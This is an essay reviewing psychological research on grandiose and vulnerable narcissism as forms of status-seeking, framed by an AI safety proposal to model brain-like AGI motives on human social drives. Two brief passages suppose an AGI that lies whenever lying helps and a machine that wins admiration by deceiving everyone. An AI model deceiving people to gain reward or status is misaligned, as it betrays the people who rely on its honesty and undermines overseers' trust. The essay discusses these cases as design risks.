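# Narcissism as a model of status motivation gone wrong, in people and in artificial agents

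## Status, narcissism and the proposal to copy human social drives

Grandiose narcissism is a personality trait that combines a strong wish for status with a belief in one's own superiority and a sense of being owed special treatment. Everyone has it to some degree. Psychologists disagree about whether it is the ordinary human wish for status gone wrong or something else that often accompanies that wish. The disagreement also matters for AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing harm. Some researchers in the field hope to model the motives of future machines on human social drives, including the wish for status. If engineers copied that wish slightly wrong, it is unclear whether the machine would resemble an ambitious person or a narcissistic one.

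Healthy ambition here means the pursuit of status through real achievement, limited by concern for other people and open to correction. The evidence about people is extensive, but nobody has built an artificial agent with human social drives, so any conclusion about one is an argument by analogy.

### Status and inclusion

Status is the respect, admiration and influence that a person has in a group. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, add that the influence must be voluntary and rest on a belief that the person is useful to others. For example, someone who wants to learn public speaking may defer to a gifted speaker and show her respect, hoping for advice. This deference depends on how useful she seems, so an unskilled person who projects enough confidence can receive it too, which is important for understanding narcissism.

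Status differs from power, which is the ability to reward and punish. A supervisor who got his job through nepotism has power over his staff but may have no status among them. Dominance, meaning rank won through fear, also falls outside the definition of status.

Inclusion is being accepted and liked by others, and psychologists call the desire for it the affiliation motive. Unlike status, inclusion doesn't rank people. Someone can be well liked by everyone in a group and still have little influence in it. People often have both status and inclusion, though, so researchers studying status have to measure both before attributing an effect to status.

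Many psychologists regard the desire for status as a basic motive, meaning that people pursue status for its own sake. Anderson and colleagues set four tests for a basic motive. Satisfying it must affect long-term well-being, and it must drive many kinds of behaviour, not be a by-product of another motive, and appear in people of different cultures, ages, sexes and personalities. On well-being, they cite studies of friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods in which status predicted happiness with an average standardised coefficient of .45, a sizeable link for this kind of research. Business students became happier if their status rose when they moved from school to a job, and less happy if it fell. As for behaviour, seven in ten office workers in one survey said they would give up a raise for a grander job title.

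Researchers disagree about whether people want status only because they want to be liked. Theorists including Mark Leary and Kennon Sheldon have proposed this, and several well-known lists of basic human motives leave status out. Anderson and colleagues reply that status still predicted well-being, self-esteem and health in every study that held acceptance constant. They also point to things people do for status that make others like them less, or at least no more. For example, people avoid asking for help, although asking tends to make others like them.

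The evidence that the wish for status is universal is limited, as Anderson and colleagues partly concede, because there is little cross-cultural research. The largest study they cite covers more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, but it measured whether people felt treated with respect and felt proud of something, which is only a rough measure of their standing in a group. It seems safe to say that the wish for status is widespread and separate from the wish to be liked, but it is less clear how uniform it is across cultures.

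The wish is also partly competitive. *Striving for superiority* reports an experiment in which 226 participants felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone had it equally. Even a group that respects all its members cannot respect each of them more than the rest.

The desire for status can lead people to help or harm others. In one experiment in the review by Anderson and colleagues, participants who learned that their group held them in high esteem then gave more to the common fund. In another, researchers heightened participants' desire for status and asked them to imagine a party guest who spills a drink on them and does not apologise. They said they would retaliate more than a control group did. The review ends with the question of which personality traits lead people to pursue status destructively, and narcissism is the obvious candidate.

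### The forms of narcissism

In their process model of how narcissistic people pursue status, Grapsas et al. (2020) divide the features of narcissism into three kinds. Agentic features include assertiveness and a belief in one's own greatness. Antagonistic features include arrogance, quarrelsomeness and a readiness to exploit people. Neurotic features include shyness, distrust and shame. Grandiose narcissism combines agentic and antagonistic features, while vulnerable narcissism combines neurotic and antagonistic ones and appears as insecurity and withdrawal. Both forms therefore involve antagonism, which includes entitlement, the settled belief that one deserves more than others regardless of what one has done.

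*Ego, Elevation, and Exclusion* (Jordan and Mahadevan, 2026) quotes statements from one questionnaire to illustrate the components of narcissism. It gives "Others say I brag too much, but everything I say is true" for the agentic component, "I'm pretty good at manipulating people" for the antagonistic, and "When I realize I have failed at something, I feel humiliated" for the neurotic.

They gave this questionnaire and others to 528 Canadian university students, three times over four weeks. Students higher in either form of narcissism wanted status more. Those higher in vulnerable narcissism also wanted inclusion more, and felt that they had neither status nor inclusion. Grandiose narcissism was unrelated to wanting inclusion, and students high in it believed that other people respected them. These are self-reports, so the grandiose students may have overestimated how much others respected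 them.

Grandiose narcissism has two sides, admiration and rivalry. *A Process × Domain Assessment of Narcissism* (Grosz, Hartmann and colleagues, 2021) describes admiration as promoting oneself, by inflating one's self-view and using charm and assertiveness to win applause. It describes rivalry as putting others down to protect oneself from a poor self-view. The two occur together often enough to count as one trait, but they have opposite associations with popularity and self-esteem, a difference that a single narcissism score can hide.

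Narcissistic personality disorder (NPD) is a clinical diagnosis. The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, now in its fifth edition, describes people who have it as grandiose, in need of admiration and lacking in empathy across many areas of their lives. A person must meet at least five of nine criteria, which include a sense of entitlement, exploitation of others, and envy. Grapsas et al. note that the disorder can represent extreme grandiose narcissism, extreme vulnerable narcissism, or both. Clinicians apply the label far more readily to the grandiose form. *Clinician Diagnostic Ratings and Countertransference Reactions Towards Grandiose and Vulnerable Narcissism* reports that, after reading case descriptions, 97.7% of clinicians described the grandiose patient in terms of NPD, while 24.2% described the vulnerable patient that way.

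NPD is rare, but its exact prevalence is uncertain. *Narcissistic Personality Disorder* (Gawda, 2026) reviews American surveys whose estimates range from 0% to 6.2% of the population. The highest estimate came from a survey of more than 34,000 people, and scoring that survey differently lowered it to 1%. The average for Western countries is 1.23%.

### How psychologists measure narcissism, and in whom

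Most of the research relies on the Narcissistic Personality Inventory (NPI), which has 40 pairs of statements. Respondents pick the statement in each pair that fits them better. One pair is "I really like to be the center of attention" and "It makes me uncomfortable to be the center of attention". The score is the number of narcissistic statements they pick, and the students in Jordan and Mahadevan's study averaged about 13.

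The NPI measures only grandiose narcissism, and it weights its components unevenly. One common breakdown, used by Grosz and colleagues, assigns eleven items to leadership and authority, ten to exhibitionism, and only four to entitlement and exploitativeness. Someone who enjoys leading and being looked at can therefore get a high total without feeling especially entitled. When a high NPI score predicts bad behaviour, we cannot tell from the total alone which component accounts for the prediction.

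The Narcissistic Admiration and Rivalry Questionnaire (NARQ) deals with part of this problem by scoring the two sides of grandiose narcissism separately. It has nine statements for admiration, such as "I am great", and nine for rivalry, such as "Most people are somehow losers". Respondents rate their agreement with each from 1 to 6. Most people score fairly low, and the average answer in the survey behind *Narcissism and Affective Polarization* was 2.35.

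Psychologists designed both questionnaires for the general population and have mostly used them there. Yet researchers often write about "narcissists" as if they were a separate kind of person. Foster and Campbell (2007), in *Are there such things as "Narcissists" in social psychology?*, looked for a break between normal respondents and narcissists in the NPI scores of 3,895 people and found none. The scores form a continuum, so a finding that narcissists do something usually means that people with higher scores, very often students, did somewhat more of it.

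It is doubtful that such findings carry over to patients. *How Do People Conceptualize Narcissism and Narcissistic Individuals?* (Smith, Proulx and Haddock, 2025) notes that the NPI's content came from an older set of diagnostic criteria for NPD, although NPI scores agree only moderately with diagnosis. *Validation of self-report measures of narcissism against a diagnostic interview* (Baggio, Iglesias and colleagues, 2022) reports on 123 psychiatric outpatients in Geneva who completed a 13-item version of the NPI and whom clinicians interviewed for NPD. The 11 patients with the disorder averaged 8.0 on the questionnaire and the others 3.1. The correlation between score and diagnosis was .498, so the two share about a quarter of their variance.

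There were only eleven cases, and most of these patients had other disorders that may have affected their answers. But an earlier study, which compared NPI scores with a graded measure of NPD symptoms, found correlations of only .54 in patients and .59 in students. Miller, Hoffman and colleagues (2008), in *An examination of the factor structure of Diagnostic and Statistical Manual*, had already warned that the large literature on the trait might not generalise to the disorder, which had received little empirical study. Trait findings are best read as findings about ordinary people, and any extension to patients as a guess.

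### Brain-like AGI and its reward function

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that would learn and plan by methods like those of the human brain. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes classes it as a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical score for what happens, and adjusts itself to score better. The version he has in mind also builds a model of the world and uses it to plan, with one part selecting actions and another estimating how well things are going. The reward function is the code that produces the score, and programmers can write it however they like. By marking events as good or bad, it shapes the goals the system develops. In Byrnes's account, innate drives play this role in people. For example, eating when hungry feels good, and after enough meals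 a person comes to want a table at a particular restaurant, although no innate drive specifies that desire.

No one yet knows how to write a reward function that gives a machine good motives. Byrnes plans for a scenario in which researchers have a brain-like AGI that pursues its reward with no regard for human welfare and lies whenever lying helps. He turns to human drives because they sometimes produce compassion, helpfulness and respect for norms, and understanding how they do so might suggest a design. He does not want to copy all of them, and he lists status-seeking, bloodlust and teenage angst among the things an AGI should probably lack. Status-seeking may be hard to leave out, because one of the drives he wants to adapt also makes people want to seem impressive. He calls this drive Approval Reward, a proposed innate reward for other people's good feelings towards oneself. Even a faithful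 copy of it could go wrong, because human drives have always operated in a human body, in a human culture and at human speed, and an AGI would have a different upbringing.

### What it means for a drive to go wrong

Whether narcissism is a status drive gone wrong depends on which of three senses of "wrong" is meant. The most familiar is that the drive harms the person who has it. According to research reviewed in *DSM‐5‐TR Criteria and Domains for Narcissistic Personality Disorder*, patients with NPD have high levels of distress, anxiety and suicidal thinking, and their relationships suffer. But for people who merely score high on grandiose narcissism, Grapsas et al. report that the trait is generally not associated with inward-turned symptoms such as depression and anxiety.

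The same trait is, however, associated with more aggression and more trouble in dealing with people. These harm others but can leave whoever has the drive content.

A drive can also fail at its function, which for a status drive means failing to bring status. This can happen because groups grant less status to people they perceive as wanting it, according to *Be careful what you wish for*. Jordan and Mahadevan cite a study of 94 people in which the more narcissistic members of a discussion group had higher status at first, but their status declined over four months. They also cite evidence that celebrities and highly paid chief executives tend to be more narcissistic than people of lower rank, so the drive does not fail everyone who has it. An admired bully harms others and may not suffer himself, but his status drive works in this sense because it brings him status.

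These senses are harder to apply to a machine. A drive can harm the machine that has it only if the machine has a welfare, and whether it does is unsettled. The drive's function is also ambiguous. On the usual evolutionary account, people want status because high rank helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Engineers would build a desire for status into a machine for their own purposes, perhaps to make it cooperative. If the machine then won enormous admiration by deceiving everyone, the drive would have gained it status without serving the designers' purpose.

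## First view: a status motive that is too strong, too narrow and too rigid

Grapsas et al. argue that grandiose narcissism is fundamentally a way of pursuing status. In their Status Pursuit in Narcissism (SPIN) model, narcissistic people want the respect and influence that everyone wants, but they want them more than other people do, more than they want to be liked, and even in situations where seeking status is out of place.

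The model's main attraction is that it uses one motive to explain two seemingly opposite habits of narcissistic people, charming strangers and insulting rivals. Status is relative, so someone can gain it by impressing the group or by making a competitor look worse. Earlier theories held that narcissistic people mainly need to think of themselves as grand, and that they use other people's admiration to meet that need. Grapsas et al. instead treat status as the goal. They think an inflated self-image is useful because people who believe in their own superiority are better at convincing others of it.

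### Three claims about the motive

Studies using several methods have found evidence that narcissistic people's status motive is unusually strong. In some, people made up stories and researchers scored them for motives. Narcissistic people's stories were more often about influencing others. This method doesn't depend on people knowing or admitting what they want, but it measures a wish for power, which overlaps with the wish for status without being the same thing. Narcissistic people also rate leadership, fame and wealth as more important than other people do, and they daydream more about heroism, glory and power.

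The claim that the motive is narrow is about conflicts between status and affection. Virgil Zeigler-Hill, a psychologist who studies narcissism, gives an example in an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. A restaurant manager who is formal with her staff may win their respect but not their affection. He writes that most people try to balance the two, but narcissistic people tend to choose status. Grapsas et al. cite a weak negative link between narcissism and stories about closeness, and evidence that narcissistic people set fewer goals related to other people's welfare. Narcissistic people even tend to rate themselves above their own partners.

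Rigidity means pursuing status without regard to the occasion. Most people will boast in a job interview but not while helping a friend move house. Narcissistic people are more likely to exaggerate their abilities even when they know others can check. Pace (2016) describes four studies by Alex Benson, Christian Jordan and Amy Christie which suggest that narcissism also contributes to resistance to subordinate roles, and that this resistance can disrupt a group. This is close to the rigidity described here, because a group needs people who will follow.

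Other evidence for rigidity is less direct. Grapsas et al. point out that narcissistic people make riskier investments and are more inclined to pursue rewards than to avoid likely losses, but a gambler who doesn't care about being respected might do the same. Rigidity has the least support of the three claims, yet it matters a good deal for whether narcissism is a malfunction, because a strong ambition is much less of a problem if it switches off when it should.

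Changes in narcissism with age also provide circumstantial support for this view. Average narcissism rises in adolescence, when rank among peers becomes very important, and seems to decline gradually after young adulthood, when many people have settled into work and turn towards partners and children. We would expect this if narcissism followed the wish for status. But much else changes over those years, and Grapsas et al. leave it to future research to check whether changing status goals explain the pattern.

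### From the motive to behaviour

In this model, a person pursues status in a loop of four steps: they choose a situation, watch for signs of status, appraise what will work, and respond. They compare the status they have with the status they want and act to close the gap. Rank is never secure, so the gap keeps reopening and the loop starts again.

Martin, a hypothetical designer who is high in narcissism, has an idea for a new product. He could develop it quietly with two colleagues, but he chooses to present it at the monthly meeting in front of the director. Narcissistic people tend to prefer public settings with a clear ranking. In the studies that Grapsas et al. cite, they chose hierarchical groups over equal ones provided they could gain status there, which suggests that they want the rank rather than the hierarchy itself.

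During the presentation Martin watches for signs of how he is doing, such as who is taking notes, who is looking at a phone and whether the director nods. When the director praises the proposal, Martin concludes that promoting himself will bring him more status. He expected this anyway, since narcissistic people tend to overrate their intelligence, looks and creativity. So he offers to lead the project and reminds the room of his earlier successes. Grapsas et al. call this the admiration pathway.

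Next a colleague, Leila, presents a design that does more and costs less, and the director asks her to lead instead. Martin is already in the situation, so the loop resumes with watching. He sees everyone's attention move to Leila and judges that praising his own design won't help, because hers is better by every measure the director cares about. He can still narrow the distance by bringing her down, so he takes the rivalry pathway, remarking that her cost figures look careless and hinting that the central idea was his.

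Grapsas et al. give three reasons why a narcissistic person would find such an attack acceptable. Martin cares less about being liked, so he doesn't much mind losing Leila's goodwill. He feels entitled to the lead and sees losing it as an injustice. He also thinks poorly of other people's abilities, and narcissistic people tend to blame their failures on whoever judged them or worked with them. An equally ambitious designer who cared about Leila's friendship might have asked to join her project, which could also have earned him some respect.

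In the model, Martin's colleagues also react, and their reactions become the next signs he watches for. If they grow cool towards him, he is likely to read the coolness as another obstacle and attack again. Over months or years, the pathway a person uses most may become a trait, so that someone who keeps winning applause becomes more self-promoting and someone who keeps meeting obstacles becomes more hostile.

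The evidence for these steps is uneven. Grapsas et al. report considerable support for the choice of situations and for the two kinds of response, but say that researchers had not directly studied watching or appraisal in relation to narcissism. Their best indirect evidence for watching is that narcissistic people, when primed with failure, were faster than others to recognise words associated with worthlessness. *Climbing up or falling down*, a later experiment, recorded children's facial muscle activity while they gained or lost status. Narcissism had no overall effect on the muscle used in smiling, but it did affect how that muscle's activity changed over the session, depending on whether the child was gaining or losing status. This is some evidence that narcissistic children respond differently to changes in status, but facial reactions don't measure attention.

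Some evidence also supports the split between the two pathways. One analysis grouped narcissistic people by their scores. Some groups had moderate admiration and low rivalry, and others had moderate to high levels of both. None had high rivalry and low admiration, which fits the idea that people attack others mainly when self-promotion fails. In daily reports, feeling that one had gained status was associated with admiration, and feeling that one had lost it was associated with rivalry.

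Neither result shows that the person made the judgement the model describes. Martin may insult Leila only because he is hurt and angry, without considering how it will affect his rank. Appraisal, the step that would make his insult a bid for status, has the least evidence. Grapsas et al. propose testing the model with field experiments that alter one step at a time. For example, researchers could teach people to see setbacks as useful lessons and then check whether they disparage others less.

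### How seeking status can cost a person status

Self-promotion works at first because a new group can easily mistake confidence for ability. Later the group learns how able a narcissistic person is and how he treats people. A strong status motive makes him promote himself more, and a narrow one leads him to discount the dislike this causes. If he is also rigid, he keeps promoting himself after it has stopped working. Grapsas et al. think that his self-promotion wears people out, and that when they withdraw their admiration he turns to rivalry, which damages his standing further.

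An experiment on a shared resource shows a similar pattern of early gain and later loss. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Narcissists, Social Status Overshadows All* describes how W. Keith Campbell and colleagues (2005) had 232 university students run imaginary forestry companies, in groups of four that shared one forest. Each company could cut up to 10 hectares a year, and the remaining forest grew back by 10% a year. If 200 hectares stood after a harvest, 20 would grow back, so each company could take 5 a year indefinitely. Taking the full 10 would shrink the forest. The game ran for 25 rounds or until the trees were gone.

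Students who scored higher on the NPI reported a stronger desire for profit, and groups with higher average scores used up their forest sooner. Grapsas et al. interpret the heavy cutting as an attempt to outperform the others, even though it used up the resources the students needed to stay ahead. That is plausible, but the students chose their harvests in private, where nobody could admire a large one, and simple greed would produce the same result. The experiment is good evidence that narcissism goes with short-sighted harvesting, but weaker evidence that the wish for status causes it.

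Carlson and DesJardins (2015), in *Do Mean Guys Always Finish First or Just Say That They Do?*, measured status itself. In their first study, 133 students met in small groups of strangers and rated one another. Those higher in narcissism gained more status at this first meeting but were no better liked, although they thought they were. In the second study, of 94 people, the more narcissistic members' early status declined over four months. Mannion (2015), in *Narcissists eventually figure out they are not especially socially valued*, reports that these groups met once a week for 10 to 20 minutes, mostly to discuss material from a psychology course, and that members rated one another three times at six-week intervals.

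*Narcissism in Action*, a study of teams in escape rooms, may help explain why early status fades. Both early and late in the study, teammates saw people high in narcissistic admiration as more confident but also more arrogant. They also saw them as less hardworking early on and less empathic later. The correlations are modest, the largest being −.36 for empathy, but they suggest that teammates can form good and bad impressions at the same time, and that the initial advantage is likely to shrink as empathy and effort start to matter more.

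Carlson and DesJardins found that the more narcissistic group members were aware that they tended to lose status, and by the end they no longer overestimated how much the group valued them. In another study of 73 people, which Mannion also describes, narcissistic people believed that their narcissistic traits helped them get ahead. Both beliefs can be true for someone who keeps meeting new people. The researchers suggest that narcissistic people may prefer short relationships because first impressions are the rewarding part. Someone who moves on every few months could repeatedly enjoy early admiration, and his loss of status in each group would not show that his approach had failed overall.

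Whether narcissistic people lose status also depends on the setting. Grapsas et al. expect them to lose it mainly in groups whose members care about getting along, such as friends. In settings built around rank, relationships are shallower and people expect one another to compete, so self-promotion may keep bringing them status. Narcissistic people do well in job interviews and often become leaders, and groups under threat are more inclined to choose dominant leaders. *The evolution of personality disorders*, a review, notes that narcissistic people quite often achieve the high status they crave, in rank, income and leadership. If the motive fails when it doesn't bring status, then it fails in some settings and succeeds in others. It is especially likely to fail in a four-month discussion group that offers no prize or promotion.

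### Wishes for status and for inclusion

The most direct way to test whether the motive is strong and narrow is to ask people what they want. In *Narcissism and the pursuit of status*, Zeigler-Hill, Vrabel and colleagues (2019) had 1,219 members of the public rate how much several motives mattered to them, including status, affiliation, finding a partner, caring for family and avoiding disease. According to Zeigler-Hill's essay for SPSP, those high in narcissistic admiration rated status above all the others. In a diary study lasting up to a week, people high in admiration felt especially good about themselves on days when they believed that others respected them. Daily events involving affiliation had no such effect.

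In *Desperately Seeking Status* (2021), Mahadevan and Jordan measured the wish for status and the wish for inclusion separately in two samples of Americans. The status statements included "I aspire, first and foremost, to be a person of importance and distinction", and a parallel set for inclusion covered being liked and having friends. They repeated this with two new samples in *Climbing the Dark Ladder* (2025), adding Machiavellianism (a cynical and manipulative disposition) and psychopathy (a callous and reckless one). The numbers below are standardised coefficients. A coefficient of .50 means that, among people who want inclusion equally, someone one standard deviation higher in the wish for status scores half a standard deviation higher on the trait.

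| Sample | Trait | Wish for status | Wish for inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahadevan and Jordan, 2021 (309 people) | Grandiose narcissism | .66 | −.28 |
| | Vulnerable narcissism | .41 | .31 |
| Mahadevan and Jordan, 2021 (367 people) | Grandiose narcissism | .58 | .10 |
| | Vulnerable narcissism | .48 | .41 |
| | Admiration | .56 | .01 |
| | Rivalry | .45 | .32 |
| Mahadevan and Jordan, 2025 (281 people) | Grandiose narcissism | .51 | .01 |
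| Mahadevan and Jordan, 2025 (310 people) | Grandiose narcissism | .50 | .09 |
| | Admiration | .56 | −.01 |
| | Rivalry | .20 | .18 |
| | Machiavellianism | .57 | −.35 |
| | Psychopathy | .33 | −.08 |

Grandiose narcissism is linked to the wish for status in all four samples, and the link is large by the standards of personality research. Its link to the wish for inclusion is near zero in two samples, slightly positive in one and negative in one. So far, these results favour the SPIN model.

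The table makes the case for narrowness look stronger than it is, because each coefficient holds the other wish constant. Without that adjustment, grandiose narcissism went with a stronger wish for inclusion in every sample (correlations of .22, .69, .31 and .37). People who want to be admired usually also want to be liked (correlations between .55 and .73). Mahadevan and Jordan suggest that grandiose narcissists may seek inclusion largely as a means to status, which would explain why the link shrinks after the adjustment. Alternatively, they may want both but want status more. Both explanations fit the claim that status comes first for them, but only the first supports the idea that they care little about being liked for its own sake.

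Live Science's *Some narcissists chase status* describes a diary study of 808 students that adds to the doubt. Narcissistic students' daily self-esteem depended on how much status *and* inclusion they felt they received from others. Those high in admiration felt good about themselves because they felt both admired and included. This conflicts with the earlier diary result, in which only status mattered. Most of the students were young, white and female, which may account for part of the difference. For now, the safest version of the narrowness claim is that narcissistic people give status more weight than inclusion, though many of them still want to belong.

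Some of the evidence for strength is also partly circular. One questionnaire that Mahadevan and Jordan used to measure grandiose narcissism includes acclaim-seeking as a component, and the NPI includes statements about liking to be the centre of attention. People who agree with such statements will also agree that they want to be important. This overlap probably doesn't explain the whole link, since psychologists have found a similar pattern in people's stories and daydreams. But it makes correlations like the .78 between the wish for status and grandiose narcissism in the sample of 367 look more impressive than they are.

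All these measures of what people want are self-reports, and none of the studies changed anyone's desire for status to see whether narcissism followed. So narcissism may lead people to want status, or the reverse. Jordan and Mahadevan note that recent models allow for a cycle in which attaining status also increases narcissism.

### What the strength of the motive leaves unexplained

Vulnerable narcissism is a more basic difficulty for this view. People high in it also want status more than most, with coefficients of .41 and .48 in the two 2021 samples, yet they are withdrawn and insecure. If a strong wish for status were enough to make someone grandiose, they would be grandiose too. The two kinds of narcissism differ most clearly in how much status people think they have. In the sample of 309, Mahadevan and Jordan found that feeling respected and admired correlated at .39 with grandiose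 narcissism and at −.08 with vulnerable narcissism.

Grapsas et al. did not offer their model as an account of vulnerable narcissism, and they have a partial answer. In their model, people promote themselves when they expect it to work, and grandiose people expect this because they have an inflated view of their own abilities. Someone with an equally strong motive but a low opinion of himself would expect to fail, and might avoid competing at all. But this answer depends heavily on the inflated self-view. If people hold that view because it helps them win status, as Grapsas et al. propose, then vulnerable people, who also want status, seem to have the same reason to hold it.

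Mahadevan and Jordan suggest that the forms of narcissism may be stages in one process. In this process, people who feel secure in their status promote themselves. When something threatens that status, they turn on their rivals, and if that fails, they become vulnerable, stop competing and look for acceptance instead. The wish for status would remain central, and the form a person's narcissism takes would depend on how successful they think they are. Mahadevan and Jordan measured each person only once, so they cannot test whether people move through these stages.

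A strong wish for status with little wish for inclusion is not unique to narcissism either. In the sample of 310 people, Machiavellianism had a coefficient of .57 for the wish for status and −.35 for the wish for inclusion, so it fits the description of a strong and narrow motive better than narcissism does. Grapsas et al. propose that Machiavellian people pursue status more selectively, for instance at work, where it gives them control over others, but not at home. Rigidity would then distinguish narcissists, and to show this, researchers would have to follow the same people across settings and see whether they stop competing when there is nothing to gain.

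## Second view: a working status gauge and an evolved strategy

Other psychologists deny that narcissism is a malfunction. They think high self-regard is part of a normal system for handling rank, one that makes people bolder when their standing is high and more cautious when it is low. The most developed version of this view is hierometer theory, which Mahadevan, Gregg and colleagues introduced in *Winners, Losers, Insiders, and Outsiders* (2016). "Hierometer" is their name for a mental gauge of one's place in a hierarchy.

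### How the gauge should work

A failed bid for status may bring embarrassment or, in some settings, a beating, so it is unwise to compete every time. Mahadevan and colleagues compare the problem to poker, in which players raise when their hand seems good and fold when their cards seem poor. Similarly, someone deciding whether to challenge a colleague has to weigh both people's abilities.

A person whom others already respect probably has skills or resources that will help her win again, so her current status is useful evidence of her chances. According to hierometer theory, self-regard, which includes both self-esteem and narcissism, rises and falls with status, and this makes people more or less assertive. The theory needs separate evidence that self-regard tracks status and that it sets assertiveness.

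In the older sociometer theory of Mark Leary and his colleagues, self-esteem tracks acceptance. Rejection lowers self-esteem, and the unpleasant feeling prompts people to win back acceptance, much as hunger prompts them to eat. In hierometer theory, by contrast, low standing makes people back down rather than try harder to recover what they have lost.

Narcissism looks like a defect to sociometer theorists because narcissistic people overestimate how warmly others accept them, as if their gauge of acceptance were stuck at a high reading. Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2018) argue instead, in *Is Self-Regard a Sociometer or a Hierometer?*, that narcissism is a different gauge, which responds to status.

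Two surveys in the 2016 paper give this reply some support. In them, 626 and 680 adults, mostly American, rated how much other people respected them (status) and liked them (inclusion). With inclusion and self-esteem held constant, status correlated with narcissism at .28 and .25. Inclusion was not associated with higher narcissism in either survey (−.05 and −.11), although it was associated with higher self-esteem. More narcissistic people also said they behaved more assertively and less warmly. These correlations fit both claims of the theory, but they would also appear if assertive people won more status and became conceited.

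### Experiments that promised status

To find out whether status affects narcissism, Mahadevan and colleagues gave 104 first-year psychology students a fake test of "social value". Its 90 questions, many adapted from other tests, appeared to measure intelligence and emotional skill. Each student then read a randomly assigned forecast. Some were told that they were in the 89th percentile for future status and that people would admire them, and others that they were in the 36th percentile and that people might see them as "foolish or inept". A separate forecast predicted high or low inclusion.

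The students then completed a 16-item version of the NPI, reworded to ask how they felt at that moment. A second experiment repeated the procedure with 259 students but measured narcissism with a single question asking them to place themselves on a scale from "humble" to "narcissistic". The table gives the average scores.

| Experiment | Measure | High status | Low status | High inclusion | Low inclusion |
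|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104 students | Narcissism (1–8) | 4.01 | 3.61 | 3.91 | 3.67 |
| | Self-esteem (1–7) | 5.35 | 4.54 | 5.22 | 4.61 |
| 259 students | Narcissism (1–8) | 4.19 | 3.79 | 3.73 | 4.22 |
| | Self-esteem (1–8) | 5.87 | 4.16 | 5.52 | 4.43 |

Students who expected high status were more narcissistic in both experiments, by about 0.4 standard deviations in the first and 0.3 in the second. Promising students inclusion had no reliable effect on narcissism in the first experiment and lowered it in the second.

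These are the best causal results for the theory, but they are weaker than they look. Neither experiment had a neutral group, so the promise of high status may have raised narcissism, or the promise of low status may have lowered it. The first experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect of inclusion. In the second, a student who had just read that people would find her cold might well have moved away from "humble" for that reason.

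The wording of the NPI is also a problem. One of its adapted statements was "Right now, I feel like I am more capable than other people." A student who has just received an excellent result on an apparent test of ability can reasonably agree without being arrogant or entitled. Promised status also raised ordinary self-esteem more than it raised narcissism. If people need a gauge of their rank, self-esteem seems to work at least as well. However, Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2021) describe earlier findings on status and self-esteem as inconsistent and point out that researchers have defined status in many ways.

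Most importantly, a gauge can respond to changes in status and still read too high. The experiments show that the average student's self-regard changes with status. They did not test whether people who are always highly narcissistic judge their rank accurately, which is where the sociometer theorists located the fault. The experiments also did not measure whether the students then behaved more assertively.

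### Status and narcissism over four weeks

A promise shown on a screen may have only a brief effect. Jordan and Mahadevan surveyed 528 students every two weeks over four weeks to test whether status and narcissism affect each other over longer periods.

An ordinary correlation could simply reflect students who are both self-important and respected in every survey, so the researchers used a model that separates each student's usual levels of narcissism and status from her ups and downs. The model estimates whether students who feel more respected than usual, perhaps after a good mark, are more narcissistic than usual two weeks later. It also estimates whether students who are more narcissistic than usual feel more respected than usual two weeks later.

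This removes the influence of anything that stays constant over the month, such as upbringing or a confident temperament. It also shows which change came first. It cannot rule out a cause that changes during the month, such as new friends who first make a student feel respected and later encourage her to boast. The study also tracked only felt status, meaning how respected the students believed they were.

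The results depended on the questionnaire. Besides the NPI, the researchers used the Five Factor Narcissism Inventory (FFNI), which has scales for several forms of narcissism, and the vulnerability scale of the Pathological Narcissism Inventory (PNI). The table gives standardised coefficients from one survey to the next, with asterisks marking statistical significance.

| Narcissism scale | Narcissism → later wish for status | Wish for status → later narcissism | Narcissism → later felt status | Felt status → later narcissism |
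|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandiose (NPI) | .15* | .16* | .11 | .04 |
| Grandiose (FFNI) | .11 | .09 | .21* | .35* |
| Agentic (FFNI) | −.06 | .08 | .03 | .21* |
| Antagonistic (FFNI) | .21* | .06 | .12 | .12* |
| Vulnerable (FFNI) | .10 | .14 | .05 | .17* |
| Vulnerable (PNI) | −.26* | −.19* | .05 | .10 |

Status and grandiose narcissism each predicted increases in the other, but on the NPI this held only for *wanting* status, and on the FFNI only for *feeling* that one had it. Some of the inconsistency may be noise, since .15 and .11 are hardly different. The two measures also had different instructions, with the students answering the NPI according to how they felt "right now". Jordan and Mahadevan did not register their predictions in advance, so the exact pattern needs a repeat study.

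The cycle in which felt status and narcissism feed each other seems to fade out over a timescale of weeks rather than spiral upwards. Even on the FFNI, a one-unit rise in felt status leads to a .35 rise in narcissism, which then adds only about .07 to felt status two weeks later (.35 × .21).

The study does not support the claim that narcissism sets assertiveness. People high in grandiose narcissism were more assertive in general, but students who were more grandiose than usual did not report more assertive behaviour two weeks later. After a rise in agentic narcissism, they reported slightly less assertive behaviour. Two weeks may be too long a gap, because in a diary study that Jordan and Mahadevan cite, people were more assertive on days when they felt more grandiose.

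When students' vulnerable narcissism rose on the PNI scale, they became less assertive and wanted both status and inclusion less. The researchers had predicted the drop in assertiveness, but they had also expected students to feel they had less status and to want it more. A rise on the FFNI scale was followed by none of these changes. Vulnerable narcissism on that scale even rose after students felt they had gained status, probably because the scale includes antagonism, which also rose. Jordan and Mahadevan suggest that people who feel unusually vulnerable may withdraw from seeking any kind of social approval.

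### Bold and cautious ways of seeking status

Vulnerable people hold back while grandiose people push forward, and a strong wish for status does not explain this difference. Mahadevan (2024), in *Conceptualizing grandiose and vulnerable narcissism as alternative status‐seeking strategies*, proposes that the two groups seek status with different strategies. Her terms come from evolutionary game theory, in which a "hawk" enters high-stakes contests and can win or lose a great deal, while a "dove" avoids them, gaining little but keeping most of what it has. In her account, grandiose narcissism is the hawk strategy and vulnerable narcissism is the dove strategy. A strategy in this sense is a pattern of behaviour that people need not have chosen deliberately.

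The proposal brings together many findings. Grandiose people take risks, seek leadership and tend to feel pride, all of which fit the hawk strategy. Vulnerable people avoid risks and open competition but still seek status by quieter means, such as buying showy luxury goods. Both groups feel entitled, but for different reasons. In one study that Mahadevan cites, grandiose people thought they were naturally deserving, whereas vulnerable people thought they had been treated unfairly.

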